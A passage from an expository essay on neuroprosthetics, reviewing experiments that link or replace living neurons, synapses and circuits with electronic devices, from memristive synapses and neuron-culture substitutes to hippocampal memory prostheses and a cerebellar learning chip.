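A copied neuron also needs connections that change with use, as real synapses do. In *Memristive synapses connect brain and silicon spiking neurons* (2020), Serb, Corna and colleagues built two electronic synapses to link three neurons in a chain. A silicon neuron drove a living neuron from a rat's hippocampus, which drove another silicon neuron. The silicon neurons were on a chip in Zurich, the rat neuron was in a dish in Padua, and the parts that stored the strength of the synapses were in Southampton.

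Each of those parts was a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on its electrical history. A suitable voltage pulse raises or lowers the resistance, which then stays at its new level for hours. In this experiment, a higher resistance represented a stronger synapse.

When the first silicon neuron fired, a computer in Zurich sent a message over the internet to Southampton. The computer there looked up the strength of the synapse and passed the signal to Padua. An electrode under the rat neuron then delivered a series of small voltage waves, repeating them more times for a stronger synapse. The waves briefly raised the neuron's voltage, much as a natural excitatory synapse does, and a strong enough input made the neuron fire. A pipette attached to the neuron recorded its spikes, which travelled back through Southampton. There, the other memristor determined how strongly they stimulated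 the silicon neuron at the end of the chain.

The team based their learning rule on a connection in the hippocampus. Dudek and Bear showed in 1992 that rapid input strengthens this connection for a long time (long-term potentiation), while slow input weakens it (long-term depression). Software in Southampton applied a simplified version of the rule. At each incoming spike, it estimated how often the receiving neuron had recently been active and decided whether to strengthen the synapse, weaken it or leave it alone. It then applied a pulse to the memristor, whose physics determined the size of the change. The memristor therefore stored the synapse's strength, while a conventional program carried out most of the learning rule. In a living synapse, molecules in and around the junction handle both storage and learning.

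The main experiment lasted 100 seconds. The first silicon neuron fired 10 times a second for 20 seconds, which was too weak an input to make the rat neuron fire. It then sped up to 25 times a second for another 20 seconds. The software strengthened the synapse, and the rat neuron began to fire. When the silicon neuron returned to 10 spikes a second, the synapse kept its new strength, and this input, previously too weak, now kept the rat neuron firing. Finally, the silicon neuron slowed to 4 spikes a second for 40 seconds. The synapse weakened below its original strength, and the rat neuron stopped firing.

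The team had less control over the synapse at the other end. It weakened for most of the run because the cells on both sides were firing slowly. It held steady only while the rat neuron was firing fast, and during that period the last silicon neuron sped up and fired in step with the rat neuron. A repeat of the experiment gave the same pattern.

Messages between the cities took 10 to 90 milliseconds, compared with about one millisecond for a natural chemical synapse. Padua timed its spikes relative to the arrival of Zurich's, which removed the outward delay from the record, but this method could not remove the delay from a round trip. The learning rule depended on firing rates, so the delay did little harm in a one-way chain, but it would be a serious problem in a circuit like the lobster's, where the cells continually affect one another. The rat neuron had no effect on the first silicon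 neuron, although its activity helped change the synapse between them. The electronics gave the rat neuron an additional input and target without taking anything away from it.

The review *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Juzekaeva and colleagues used a conducting-polymer memristor to link two cortical neurons in slices of rat brain that had no natural connection to each other. At first, the memristor's resistance was high, and a spike in one cell produced only a small bump in the other's voltage. Repeated spikes gradually lowered the resistance, so no software had to decide when to strengthen the link. Once the resistance had dropped to about half, the receiving cell fired reliably. Such devices do not yet fully reproduce some key synaptic behaviours, according to another review, *Neural vs Neuromorphic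 Interfaces* (2025).

### Synapses that respond to dopamine

All these links were electrical, whereas most synapses in the brain work by releasing a chemical. In *A biohybrid synapse with neurotransmitter-mediated plasticity*, Keene, Lubrano and colleagues (2020) used dopamine released by living cells to change the strength of an artificial synapse. They grew PC-12 cells, a line of hormone-secreting rat cells, on a transistor made of a soft conducting polymer. PC-12 cells are not neurons, but they package and release dopamine in a similar way.

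The cells lay on the transistor's control electrode, or gate. When the team applied a 0.3-volt pulse to the gate, nearby dopamine molecules gave up electrons to it and turned into another substance. The extra charge on the gate made ions move through the surrounding fluid into the transistor's channel, changing how well it conducted. The reaction doesn't reverse, so part of the change remained after the pulse ended. Without dopamine, the same pulse had only a temporary effect. A lasting change therefore needed both dopamine from the cells and a pulse at the device. This resembles Hebb's rule that a connection changes when the cells on both sides are active together.

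After the cells had released dopamine for two hours, each of 15 pulses lowered the conductance by about 8.4 microsiemens. The change was still there two hours later. By then more dopamine had built up, and a new set of pulses had a 40 percent larger effect. The team also washed the dopamine away and then stimulated the cells with potassium chloride. A moderate dose had no measurable effect, while twice that dose lowered the conductance by 5.4 microsiemens per pulse. The device evidently needs a large amount of dopamine, whereas a living synapse responds to single packets of transmitter within milliseconds. Keene and colleagues expect that much smaller devices could detect single packets.

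A living cell also clears away used dopamine. The team imitated this by pumping fresh fluid through a tiny channel, and at high flow rates the conductance recovered, with help from oxygen in the fluid. The gate is only a rough imitation of a receptor, because it reacts with dopamine that gives up electrons easily instead of recognising the molecule's shape. The signal ran only from the cells to the device. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers develop artificial synapse that works with living cells* describes the design as so early that the main aim was to make it work.

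A substitute for a dopamine neuron would have to release dopamine as well as detect it. Chen Xiaodong's group at Nanyang Technological University (2022) built a device that does both. A carbon sensor detects dopamine, a memristor processes the signal, and a gel releases more dopamine when it warms up. The device is a crude version of the "synron" in the philosophers' story, with a gel in place of the artificial vesicles. Warming a gel is probably far slower than emptying a vesicle.

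The review *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Bioelectronics* (2026) describes later versions of the dopamine-driven synapse that are flexible or fully printed, and a way to tell dopamine from similar molecules by how the device's response develops over time. *Dopamine-Mediated Attenuation of OECT-Based Aqueous Artificial Chemical Synapses* (2026) presents another design, in which added dopamine weakens both excitatory and inhibitory signals. This is closer to dopamine's role in parts of the brain, where it changes how strongly cells respond to their other inputs. These devices have a chemical sensitivity that the electronic lobster neuron, which was purely electrical, lacked, though so far for only one chemical at a time.

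### Lower voltages and living tissue

Electronic neurons have usually run at higher voltages than living ones. Abu-Hassan and colleagues had to scale up the cell's voltage twelvefold to fit the range of their chip. In 2025, Shuai Fu, Jun Yao and others at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built an artificial neuron around a memristor that switches at about 60 millivolts and 1.7 billionths of an ampere, according to the technology site Refractor. Yao said that earlier versions used 10 times the voltage and 100 times the power.

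The low voltage comes from protein nanowires made by the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*. A memristor of this type switches on when silver ions turn into metal and form a thin bridge between its electrodes. The nanowires make that conversion easier, according to *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors*, which reported a forerunner of the device in 2020. A neuron's spike is about 100 millivolts high, so it could in principle switch such a memristor without an amplifier. But matching the voltage does not solve the problem of contact, because an electrode outside a cell usually picks up less than one millivolt of the spike, and a pipette that reaches the full voltage damages the cell before long.

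Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Photo‐Patternable Solid‐State Electrolyte*, implanted an artificial neuron in an anaesthetised mouse. It consists of transistors made from conducting polymers on a plastic film 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. An input current charges the circuit until it reaches a threshold, fires a spike of 0.3 to 0.4 volts and resets. The team wrapped the device's electrodes around the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. When they switched the device on, the mouse's heart rate fell by 2 to 4 percent, about as much as with ordinary electrical stimulation at a similar rate. The nerve was intact and the device took no signals from it, so the device worked as a stimulator, though it produces pulses somewhat as a neuron does.

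In April 2026, Mark Hersam's group at Northwestern University published an artificial neuron printed from inks containing molybdenum disulfide and graphene. The inks also contain a polymer that other engineers burn away after printing. Hersam's group leaves some of it in place, and the current then breaks it down unevenly until a narrow conducting path forms. This path gives the device its sudden, spike-like response, and the group can adjust the device to produce single spikes, steady firing or bursts. Northwestern's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* reports that Indira Raman's laboratory applied the device's signals to slices of mouse cerebellum, and the neurons there fired in response. Hersam says that earlier artificial neurons spiked either too slowly or too fast for this.

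Here too, the signals ran only from the device to the cells. Timothée Levi, who builds artificial neurons at the University of Bordeaux and had no part in the work, told Live Science in *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* that researchers can control such devices only for short periods so far. He does not think they are ready to become permanent parts of a human brain. Hersam lists circuits first among the work that remains. His field has devices that imitate different parts of the nervous system but has not yet combined them into a system that does the whole job.

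## Replacing part of a neuron culture with a chip

Replacing one neuron or one synapse leaves almost all of a network unchanged. A larger replacement is easiest to try in a culture. Researchers separate the cells of a rat embryo's cortex or hippocampus, spread them over a multi-electrode array (a surface with many electrodes that record from and stimulate the neurons on it) and keep the dish in an incubator. Within a few weeks the cells have formed new connections and fire without outside input. Much of this firing comes in network bursts, when neurons across the dish fire together for a fraction of a second. A cortical culture typically produces a burst every one to ten seconds.

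A culture has no senses, and its cells lie flat, without the brain's orderly arrangement. But the cells continually affect one another, and an experimenter can cut the network in two, record from dozens of places at once and send signals back in.

### A network with its bridge cut

In 2019, Stefano Buccelli and colleagues reported replacing half of such a network with a chip. *Neuromorphic-Based Neuroprostheses for Brain Rewiring* (Chiappalone, Cota and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which came out of BrainBow, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2015. The team grew rat cortical neurons in two groups. A silicone mask kept the cell bodies apart while nerve fibres grew through tiny channels between the groups, which burst together. The team then cut the fibres with a laser. Both groups kept firing, but their bursts were no longer correlated.

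The first repair was a simple relay that used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular job. The chip detected spikes on every recording channel, and when it found a network burst in one group, it triggered an electrical pulse to the other. The processing took less than a millisecond.

The team measured the repair by the cross-correlation between the two groups, which is high when their activity rises and falls together. It was high before the cut, dropped to zero after it, partly recovered while the relay was on, and returned to zero once the relay was off. Turning the relay off was a useful control, because some of the correlation should have remained if the fibres had grown back or the pulses had lastingly changed the cells.

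### An artificial group in place of a living one

In further experiments, the team replaced the activity of one whole group with a spiking neural network, an artificial network whose units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do. The units followed a model that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003:

$$v' = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - u + I, \qquad u' = a(bv - u)$$

Here $v$ is the voltage in millivolts, $u$ is a slower variable that pulls the voltage down, and $I$ is the input. When $v$ reaches 30, the unit has fired, so $v$ returns to $c$ and $u$ rises by $d$. Different choices of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ give steady firing, bursts and many other patterns. The model is simpler than the four equations of the electronic lobster neuron, and a small chip can run many copies of it in real time.

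When the living cells fired a burst, the chip stimulated 10 excitatory units of the artificial network. If that set off a burst there, the chip sent an electrical pulse back to the dish. Bursts also began in the artificial network and spread to the living cells. The living cells' burst then triggered a stimulus back to the artificial network, but this had little effect because the network had just fired its own burst. This brief drop in responsiveness kept the two sides from setting each other off endlessly. Chiappalone and colleagues report that correlation partly recovered, similar to the recovery with the relay.

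The artificial network and the living cells clearly influenced each other in real time, which most devices built to imitate single neurons have not achieved. But the network only loosely matched the group of neurons it replaced. The signals sent in each direction indicated only that a burst had occurred, not which cells had fired. A plain relay also produced a similar recovery, so the result is weak evidence that the artificial network resembled the original group. The recordings could hardly have supported a closer copy, because each group had about 1,000 neurons per square millimetre and no more than 30 electrodes.

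A 2013 paper from the project, *In vitro large-scale experimental and theoretical studies*, describes the aim as a chip that reproduces the function of a damaged circuit without copying its architecture. That is sensible for a medical device, but Chalmers's functional isomorph must also reproduce the architecture, component by component.

Both groups of cells also kept bursting after the laser cut, so the group that the chip replaced was disconnected from the circuit but still alive. This is a little like the old tissue in Moravec's story before the surgeon removes it.

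### Sixty electrodes, sixty artificial neurons

In *ReplaceNet*, Hwang, Hwang and colleagues (2023) tried to match a culture's activity spike by spike. They grew rat hippocampal neurons on an array with 60 electrodes and recorded the spontaneous activity of one culture for 10 minutes every 12 hours over 10 days (20 sessions). They then built a network of 60 artificial neurons, one for each electrode, in which every neuron could receive input from all the others.

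The neuron model is about as simple as a spiking model can be:

$$\tau \frac{dv_j}{dt} = (E_{rest} - v_j) + \sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta(t - t_i)$$

The voltage $v_j$ of neuron $j$ drifts towards its resting level $E_{rest}$ of −70 millivolts with a time constant $\tau$ of 10 milliseconds. When neuron $i$ fires at time $t_i$, marked by $\delta$, $v_j$ shifts by an amount that depends on the weight $w_{ij}$, the strength of the connection. If the voltage passes −55 millivolts, neuron $j$ fires and resets. The model does not include ion channels or the shape of spikes. The network advances in steps of one millisecond.

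Training adjusts the weights until each artificial neuron fires when its electrode recorded a spike. The team compared three similar learning rules, and the one called ReSuMe is the easiest to follow:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = (S_j^d - S_j^o)(a_d + x_i)$$

$S_j^d$ represents the spikes recorded at electrode $j$, and $S_j^o$ represents the spikes of the artificial neuron. The trace $x_i$ jumps whenever neuron $i$ fires and then decays, and $a_d$ is a constant. If the electrode recorded a spike but the artificial neuron did not fire, the weights increase, with the largest increases for inputs from neurons that had just fired. If the artificial neuron fired but the electrode recorded no spike, the weights decrease. The weights stay the same when the two match.

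The team wanted a network small enough for an implant, so they used a second rule to choose which connections to keep. It favoured a connection from $i$ to $j$ if $i$ tended to fire shortly before $j$. Each neuron kept 12 inputs. A small FPGA computed each one-millisecond step of the reduced network in 22 microseconds, which is fast enough to run in real time.

### The score and how it fell

To score a prediction, the team blurred each spike into a small bell-shaped curve, so that a near miss still earned some credit, and compared the two blurred records:

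$$C = \frac{\vec{s}_d \cdot \vec{s}_o}{|\vec{s}_d||\vec{s}_o|}$$

$\vec{s}_d$ is the recorded activity and $\vec{s}_o$ is the prediction. Identical records score 1, and records with no overlap score 0. Unlike Abu-Hassan and colleagues' spike coincidence factor, this score doesn't subtract the matches expected by chance. Cultures do much of their firing in bursts, so a model that burst at the right moments could score fairly well even if the spikes within each burst were shuffled. A score of 0.72 is therefore not obviously a better match than the 29 percent that the model of a single hippocampal cell achieved.

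The team first tested the network with no neurons replaced. They trained it on the first 8 minutes of a session and tested it on the last 2, always supplying the recorded spikes as input. Over ten sessions the mean score was between 0.76 and 0.79, depending on the learning rule. Electrodes that picked up few spikes scored lower, because they gave the network little to learn from.

For the replacement test, they trained the network on the first 15 sessions and tested it on the last 5. During the test, they replaced the recordings from some of the electrodes with the output of the corresponding artificial neurons. The score fell as they raised the replaced share from 0 to 50 percent. With half the electrodes replaced, the score was still above 0.72 under all three learning rules, and the artificial neurons burst at about the right times. With 12 inputs per neuron, the network could still score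 about 0.70 at that share. This is quite a good result, given that the last test session came 60 hours after the last training session and the connections in a living culture keep changing.

The percentages refer to electrodes, though, and replacing half of the electrodes is very different from replacing half of the neurons. The team seeded 1,000 cells per square millimetre, and an array of this type covers about 2 square millimetres, so roughly 2,000 cells lay under the 60 electrodes.

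### How errors feed on themselves

The score falls as more neurons are replaced because the network is recurrent, meaning its connections form loops. If half the neurons are replaced, a false spike from one artificial neuron becomes an input to others one millisecond later. It may push one of them past its threshold, causing another false spike that can spread in turn. A missing spike can spread in the same way. Errors don't carry over when no neurons are replaced, because each step starts from recorded spikes.

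The recorded half of the network limits errors because it supplies correct input at every step. As the replaced share grows, more of the input may be wrong. At 100 percent, the artificial network would run entirely on its own output. The test stopped at 50 percent, so it doesn't show what would happen at full replacement.

### A replacement computed from recordings

The ReplaceNet team ran the substitution on spikes that they had already recorded. Nobody removed or silenced a neuron, and no living cell received a signal from the chip. Hwang and colleagues state that they assumed a stimulation system that could carry every spike across the boundary, and they leave closing the loop to future work.

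The test is easier than a real replacement because the neurons that the team would later "replace" were alive and connected during the recording, and they helped determine when the other half fired. The input to the artificial neurons therefore already contained traces of the "replaced" neurons' activity. The score at 50 percent measures how well a model can predict activity at half the recording sites of an intact culture from activity at the other half.

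If the chip drove the culture, its mistakes would also change what the living cells did next, and the effects might spread widely. In the hybrid of a cortical culture and a hardware network described in *Closed-loop control of a modular neuromorphic biohybrid* (2018), controlling the activity of one module also affected a sparsely connected region downstream. Living synapses might adapt and make up for some of the errors, or they might make things worse. Recordings can't show which would happen, because recorded activity doesn't change in response to the chip.

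### Sending an artificial network's output by light

Three years before ReplaceNet, another group worked on the missing step of getting detailed signals into living cells. In *Toward neuroprosthetic real-time communication from in silico to biological neuronal network* (2020), Mosbacher, Khoyratee and colleagues used optogenetics to make cultured cortical neurons respond to light, giving them the gene for a light-sensitive ion channel. About 70 percent of the neurons produced the channel, and blue light could make those cells fire.

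The artificial network had 100 Izhikevich units, 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory. Each of 64 excitatory units controlled one square of an 8-by-8 image, and the square was bright when its unit was firing. Whenever enough of these units fired together, a modified video projector shone the image through a microscope onto a patch of the culture 0.8 millimetres across. It flashed each image five times in about a third of a second. Electrodes and a camera recorded the cells' responses.

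The team then tested whether the culture's response depended on the details of the image. They reasoned that if information was getting through, similar images should produce similar responses, so they compared the similarity of pairs of images with the similarity of the responses to them. They measured the similarity of two images as the number of squares lit in both, divided by the number lit in at least one. Standard measures from information theory would have required many repetitions of each image, and the sessions of 11 to 40 minutes were too short for that.

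Across 12 sessions, information passed well only when the artificial network's bursts drove the culture's bursts and suppressed those the culture would have produced by itself. Even then, the informative responses were the moderate ones that occurred between culture-wide bursts and grew in proportion to the stimulus. Presumably, so many cells fire in a culture-wide burst that the details of the image are lost. A substitute that has to set its neighbours' rhythm before they respond to it in detail is acting as a pacemaker, a role that few neurons in a brain have.

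The artificial network also received no signals from the culture, although the signals it sent were detailed. Buccelli's experiment had signals in both directions, but they carried almost no detail.

### Faster two-way links

Newer hardware could combine the two. *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*, a 2025 review, describes a system that stimulates individual cells through 32 channels less than a millisecond after it detects a spike. It also covers a more recent chip, by Wang and colleagues, with 1,024 electrodes that can each record and stimulate. The best closed-loop optical platforms, which combine imaging with light stimulation, have delays of tens of milliseconds, according to another 2025 review, *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*. A ReplaceNet neuron takes its input one millisecond after the previous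 step, so it would need an electrical system.

Medical Xpress reported in *Innovative system enhances biological-artificial interactions in neurological research* (2024) that researchers from France, Japan and Italy had built BiœmuS, a low-cost artificial network for two-way experiments with living cells. In *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network* (2025), Mishler, Yun and colleagues connected small artificial networks in both directions with single cortical neurons in monkeys. This gave those neurons extra connections but replaced no neurons.

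A real version of the ReplaceNet test would also have to stop the replaced neurons from firing. Chiappalone and colleagues note that some light-sensitive proteins suppress firing instead of triggering it, so light might work for this too. An experimenter could in principle use light to silence the cells at 30 recording sites, have artificial neurons drive the neurons those cells normally drive, and then turn off the light so the living cells take over again.

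## Electronic substitutes for the hippocampus and the cerebellum

A neuron culture has no task, so it is hard to say what a chip that replaces part of it should achieve. When a chip replaces part of a working brain, an experimenter can test whether the animal still performs the task that part handled. The best-known attempt of this kind is a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, which Theodore Berger and Dong Song, biomedical engineers at the University of Southern California (USC), have spent decades developing with Sam Deadwyler and Robert Hampson of Wake Forest in North Carolina.

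A memory prosthesis has brain tissue on both sides, as *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* points out, whereas an artificial retina connects the outside world to the nervous system. The memory prosthesis has to pick up one region's spikes and turn them into signals that the next region can use.

### The route through the hippocampus

Signals enter the hippocampus from the entorhinal cortex, which combines information from many other areas. They pass through the dentate gyrus, then CA3, then CA1, and return to the entorhinal cortex. The CA3 cells also connect to one another. According to the review *Advances in neuroprostheses*, these loops let CA3 associate the parts of an experience and complete a pattern from a fragment. CA1 combines the signals from CA3 with signals directly from the entorhinal cortex. *Impact of the entorhinal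 feed-forward connection to the CA3 on hippocampal coding* describes the purpose of such shortcuts around the dentate gyrus as unclear.

People who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can no longer form lasting memories of events, but they remain awake and can hold a conversation. The hippocampus is therefore much more central than a sense organ, though experience in the moment seems to continue without it.

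### A chip in place of CA3

A thin slice cut across a rat's hippocampus keeps the route from the dentate gyrus to CA1 intact, and it survives for hours in a dish. By 2006, Berger's group had used such slices to test a substitute for CA3. They cut the axons from CA3 to CA1. An array of electrodes, laid out to fit the anatomy of the slice, recorded the output of the dentate gyrus and passed it to a chip containing a model of how CA3 responds to its inputs. The chip's output stimulated the fibres that feed CA1, and the responses in CA1 closely matched those of intact slices.

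This was a real substitution, because the living CA3 could no longer send signals to CA1 and the chip performed CA3's function instead. But the match was coarse. The group measured field potentials, the summed voltage of many cells near an electrode. Two quite different sets of active cells could produce the same sum, and a memory presumably depends on which cells fire.

A later experiment by the group, *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output* (2013), addressed how strongly to stimulate. Doubling a pulse's strength does not double CA1's response, which also depends on earlier pulses. In six slices, the team built one model that predicted CA1's response from the activity of the dentate gyrus, and another that predicted its response to electrical pulses of different strengths. They then ran the second model backwards to find the pulse strength that would produce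 the response they wanted.

The mean squared error, normalised for the size of the responses, was 15 percent, compared with 35 percent in four earlier experiments that ignored the nonlinearity. On the usual definition, this means that the typical error was nearly 40 percent of the size of a typical response, so the paper's claim of accurate replication is a little overstated. The team left CA3 connected this time and worked out the pulses from recordings they had already made.

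The method only has to work out what CA1 should do. It needs no model of CA3, so nothing in it corresponds to CA3's cells. The team also raises a problem for medical use, which is that nobody can record the healthy output the device should reproduce if a patient's hippocampus is already damaged. The team suggests starting from a generic model based on healthy animals and relying on the rest of the brain to adapt to its errors.

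### Predicting spikes from spikes

For animals that were awake and moving, the group needed a model of individual neurons. Their multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model takes the spikes of several CA3 neurons and predicts the spikes of several CA1 neurons. For each CA1 neuron, it adds up a quantity $w$ that works like a membrane voltage:

$$w(t) = k_0 + \sum_i \sum_{\tau} k_i(\tau)\,x_i(t-\tau) + \sum_i \sum_{\tau_1<\tau_2} k_i(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,x_i(t-\tau_1)\,x_i(t-\tau_2) + \sum_{\tau} h(\tau)\,y(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

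$$y(t) = 1 \ \text{if}\ w(t) \ge \theta, \quad \text{otherwise}\ 0$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is 1 if CA3 neuron $i$ fired at time $t$ and 0 if it did not, and $y(t)$ is the same for the CA1 neuron. The constant $k_0$ is a baseline, and the function $k_i(\tau)$, called a kernel, gives the effect of a single spike that arrived $\tau$ milliseconds ago. The second kernel adjusts for pairs of spikes from the same neuron, because two spikes in quick succession can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The function $h$ describes how the CA1 neuron's own recent spikes affect it, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\theta$ is the threshold.

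Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 1 and the baseline is 0. CA3 neuron A fired 30 and 10 milliseconds ago, and neuron B fired 4 milliseconds ago. A's older spike now contributes 0.1, its newer spike 0.5 and B's spike 0.3, for a total of 0.9, which is below the threshold. But because A's two spikes came close together, the pair adds another 0.2, which brings the total to 1.1, and the CA1 neuron fires. If the CA1 neuron had also fired a few milliseconds earlier, $h$ might subtract 0.4, leaving 0.7 and no spike. Noise makes both outcomes probabilistic. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the neuron fires about 69 percent of the time in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

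Fitting the kernels directly to recordings would take far too much data. If the model covers the past half second in steps of 2 milliseconds, each input neuron has more than 31,000 possible pairs of delays. The group therefore builds each kernel from a few standard decaying curves, called Laguerre functions. With three curves, six numbers describe all the pairs. A later version drops the terms that contribute little, which cuts the number of free parameters about tenfold, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics*.

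According to the same review, the model predicted CA1 spikes accurately in eight patients with epilepsy. One of the checks was a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the observed pattern of intervals between spikes with the pattern expected from the predicted probabilities. A model can pass this test without predicting the timing of every spike.

In the animals and patients, the device takes its input from living CA3 cells, computes the step from CA3 to CA1, and delivers its output through electrodes in CA1. It therefore needs a working CA3, whereas the chip in the slice replaced CA3.

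### Rats with a blocked hippocampus

The group published its main rat experiment in 2011. Each rat pressed one of two levers, waited, and then had to press the other for a drink of water. The group recorded spikes in CA3 and CA1 during the task and fitted the model to trials in which the rats remembered correctly.

The team then gave the rats a drug that interfered with synaptic transmission in the hippocampus. Mankin reports in *Restoring Memory, Repairing Damaged Brains With An Artificial Hippocampus* that the animals still knew the rule of the task, but could remember for only 5 to 10 seconds which lever they had pressed. When the team stimulated CA1 with patterns from the model, the rats' performance recovered. The same kind of stimulation also improved the memory of rats that had received no drug.

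The experiments on drugged rats are the closest this line of work has come to substitution in a behaving animal. The drug suppressed a function, and the device partly supplied it. The drug did not remove the cells, and it left some memory intact, so the device was working alongside a weakened hippocampus. Unlike a lesion, a drug wears off, so an experimenter can test the same animal with its own circuit working, with that circuit blocked, and with the device switched on.

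The team then tested monkeys, which had to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. They first applied the model to the prefrontal cortex, predicting the firing of cells in a deep layer from that of cells nearer the surface. Stimulation with the predicted patterns improved the monkeys' choices and restored their performance after cocaine had impaired it. In a later study of the monkeys' hippocampus, the stimulation helped on difficult trials. The hippocampus was healthy, so the pulses added to signals already reaching CA1.

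### Patients with epilepsy

Surgeons sometimes place temporary electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures begin. Some of these patients agreed to take memory tests while the electrodes were in place. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported the first results from eight such patients in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*.

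The patients saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, and after a short delay picked it out from four or five images on a screen. The team used recordings from correct trials to fit a model for each patient, then stimulated CA1 with the model's patterns while the patient looked at a new image. Performance rose by 37 percent over baseline. In a second test, the patients tried to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and performance improved by about 35 percent.

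Accounts of the stimulation differ slightly. USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) says the team played back a code for correct performance. According to a later paper by the same group, the model ran during the session and computed a new pattern for each trial from the current activity in CA3. Only the second account describes a closed loop, and it is probably more reliable because it comes from the researchers themselves.

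The control was random stimulation of the same strength and frequency, which left memory unchanged or made it worse. Without this control, stimulating the hippocampus might have helped just by making the patients more alert or changing the general state of the tissue. The timing and location of the pulses evidently made a difference. Wicks, Witcher and colleagues' conference abstract, *Improvement in Delayed Recognition Using a Novel Neural Prosthesis for the Human Hippocampus*, notes that fixed stimulation of the hippocampus had impaired memory in several earlier studies.

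### Fixed patterns for animals and tools

In 2024, the group published a test of a simpler method in 14 patients, seven of whom had intact memory (Roeder, She and colleagues, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*). They tried to find a pattern of hippocampal activity for each of five kinds of picture: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, they worked out the activity that went with each category and removed whatever the categories had in common. This left a fixed four-second pattern of pulses on up to 16 electrode channels.

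During the stimulation session, the patients saw a picture, touched it, waited 3 to 5 seconds and then found it again among three others. On some trials the stimulation matched the picture's category, on others it matched the wrong category, and on many there was none. The task was meant to make the patients pay attention, and it was so easy that they rarely made more than two errors in 150 trials. The memory test came 15 to 75 minutes later, when they rated how familiar a series of pictures looked.

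The team compared stimulated and unstimulated trials separately for each patient and category, which gave 67 usable combinations.

| Stimulation | Memory significantly better | Memory significantly worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for the right category | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Pattern for a wrong category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

At the 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about seven significant results in 134 comparisons, but the team found 30, so the stimulation probably did affect memory. The evidence that a pattern carried the content of its category is much weaker. Patterns for the wrong category changed memory about as often as patterns for the right one, and the difference between the 9-to-5 and 7-to-9 splits could easily be luck. Each combination had only six or seven trials with the right pattern, and Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power at about 10 percent.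 They acknowledge that the patterns were less specific than they had intended.

All nine improvements with the right pattern occurred in the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. No patient with intact memory improved in any category with the right pattern, though one improved slightly overall. Random stimulation lowered performance in the five patients who also received it.

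A device of this kind delivers a prepared pattern when a picture appears. It does not respond to the brain while it is running, so it would deliver the same pattern if CA3 were silent.

Neither trial appears to have led to published descriptions of how the stimulation felt. The closest thing is the familiarity ratings, which concern the pictures. The researchers could easily have asked the patients whether they could tell which test trials included stimulation, and the answer would be of some interest to philosophers. Users of sensory implants have given much more detailed descriptions of what they perceive.

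Larger trials have not yet established how widely the method works. In Freethink's *Brain-zapping tech improves memory by more than 50%*, Hampson says the group needs to test it in people with Alzheimer's disease and possibly stroke. The electrodes could record from and stimulate only 40 to 100 neurons, but Song thinks a practical device would have to stimulate hundreds or thousands. *Advances in neuroprostheses* still calls the approach largely exploratory.

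### Why a boost is not a replacement

Ordinary deep brain stimulation sends regular pulses into a region, whereas the memory prosthesis sends pulses that imitate the tissue's own signals. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* treats this difference as the defining feature of such devices. The prosthesis did not take over the tissue's role in the patients, because CA3 and CA1 were still connected and CA1 received the natural signals along with the artificial ones. Wake Forest Baptist's announcement of the 2018 study describes the stimulation as a boost to the patient's memory function, not a replacement for it.

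The size of the improvement is evidence against treating these trials as replacement, because a perfect substitute for a healthy circuit would leave performance unchanged. If the model had only predicted the spikes that CA1 was about to produce, adding them would have been pointless. The model helped because the team had fitted it to successful trials, so it pushed the hippocampus towards the activity seen in those trials.

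The group makes a similar distinction. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* warns that, as damage spreads, stimulation that relies on the patient's own network may stop working. A true prosthesis would then have to replace the output of the hippocampus. By that standard, the device used in the cut slice was a true prosthesis, the one used in the drugged rats came fairly close, and the one used in the patients was not.

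### A chip that acquires a blink

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to time and coordinate movements. People with severe damage to it move clumsily but are clearly conscious, so it is a less promising place than the hippocampus to look for changes in experience. Its advantage is that biologists know a lot about its wiring.

They often study it with a simple form of learning. An animal hears a sound, and a fraction of a second later a puff of air hits its eye. After many repetitions, the animal blinks in response to the sound, in time for the puff. Damage to the relevant part of the cerebellum permanently abolishes this learned blink. Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015), in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, built a chip to take over the learning.

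In the living circuit, the sound signal arrives through the pontine nuclei and the puff signal through the inferior olive. Both reach the Purkinje cells, which normally inhibit the cerebellum's output cells. At first, the sound excites the Purkinje cells, so the output cells stay quiet. Each time the puff arrives during the sound, the synapses that carry the sound signal weaken. Eventually the Purkinje cells pause partway through the sound, which lets the output cells trigger a blink. As the synapses weaken further, the pause comes earlier.

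A feedback connection limits this process. The output cells also inhibit the inferior olive, so a well-timed blink command blocks the puff signal. The Purkinje cells then receive the sound alone, and the synapses strengthen a little. If the experimenter stops giving puffs, the synapses keep strengthening and the learned blink disappears, which psychologists call extinction.

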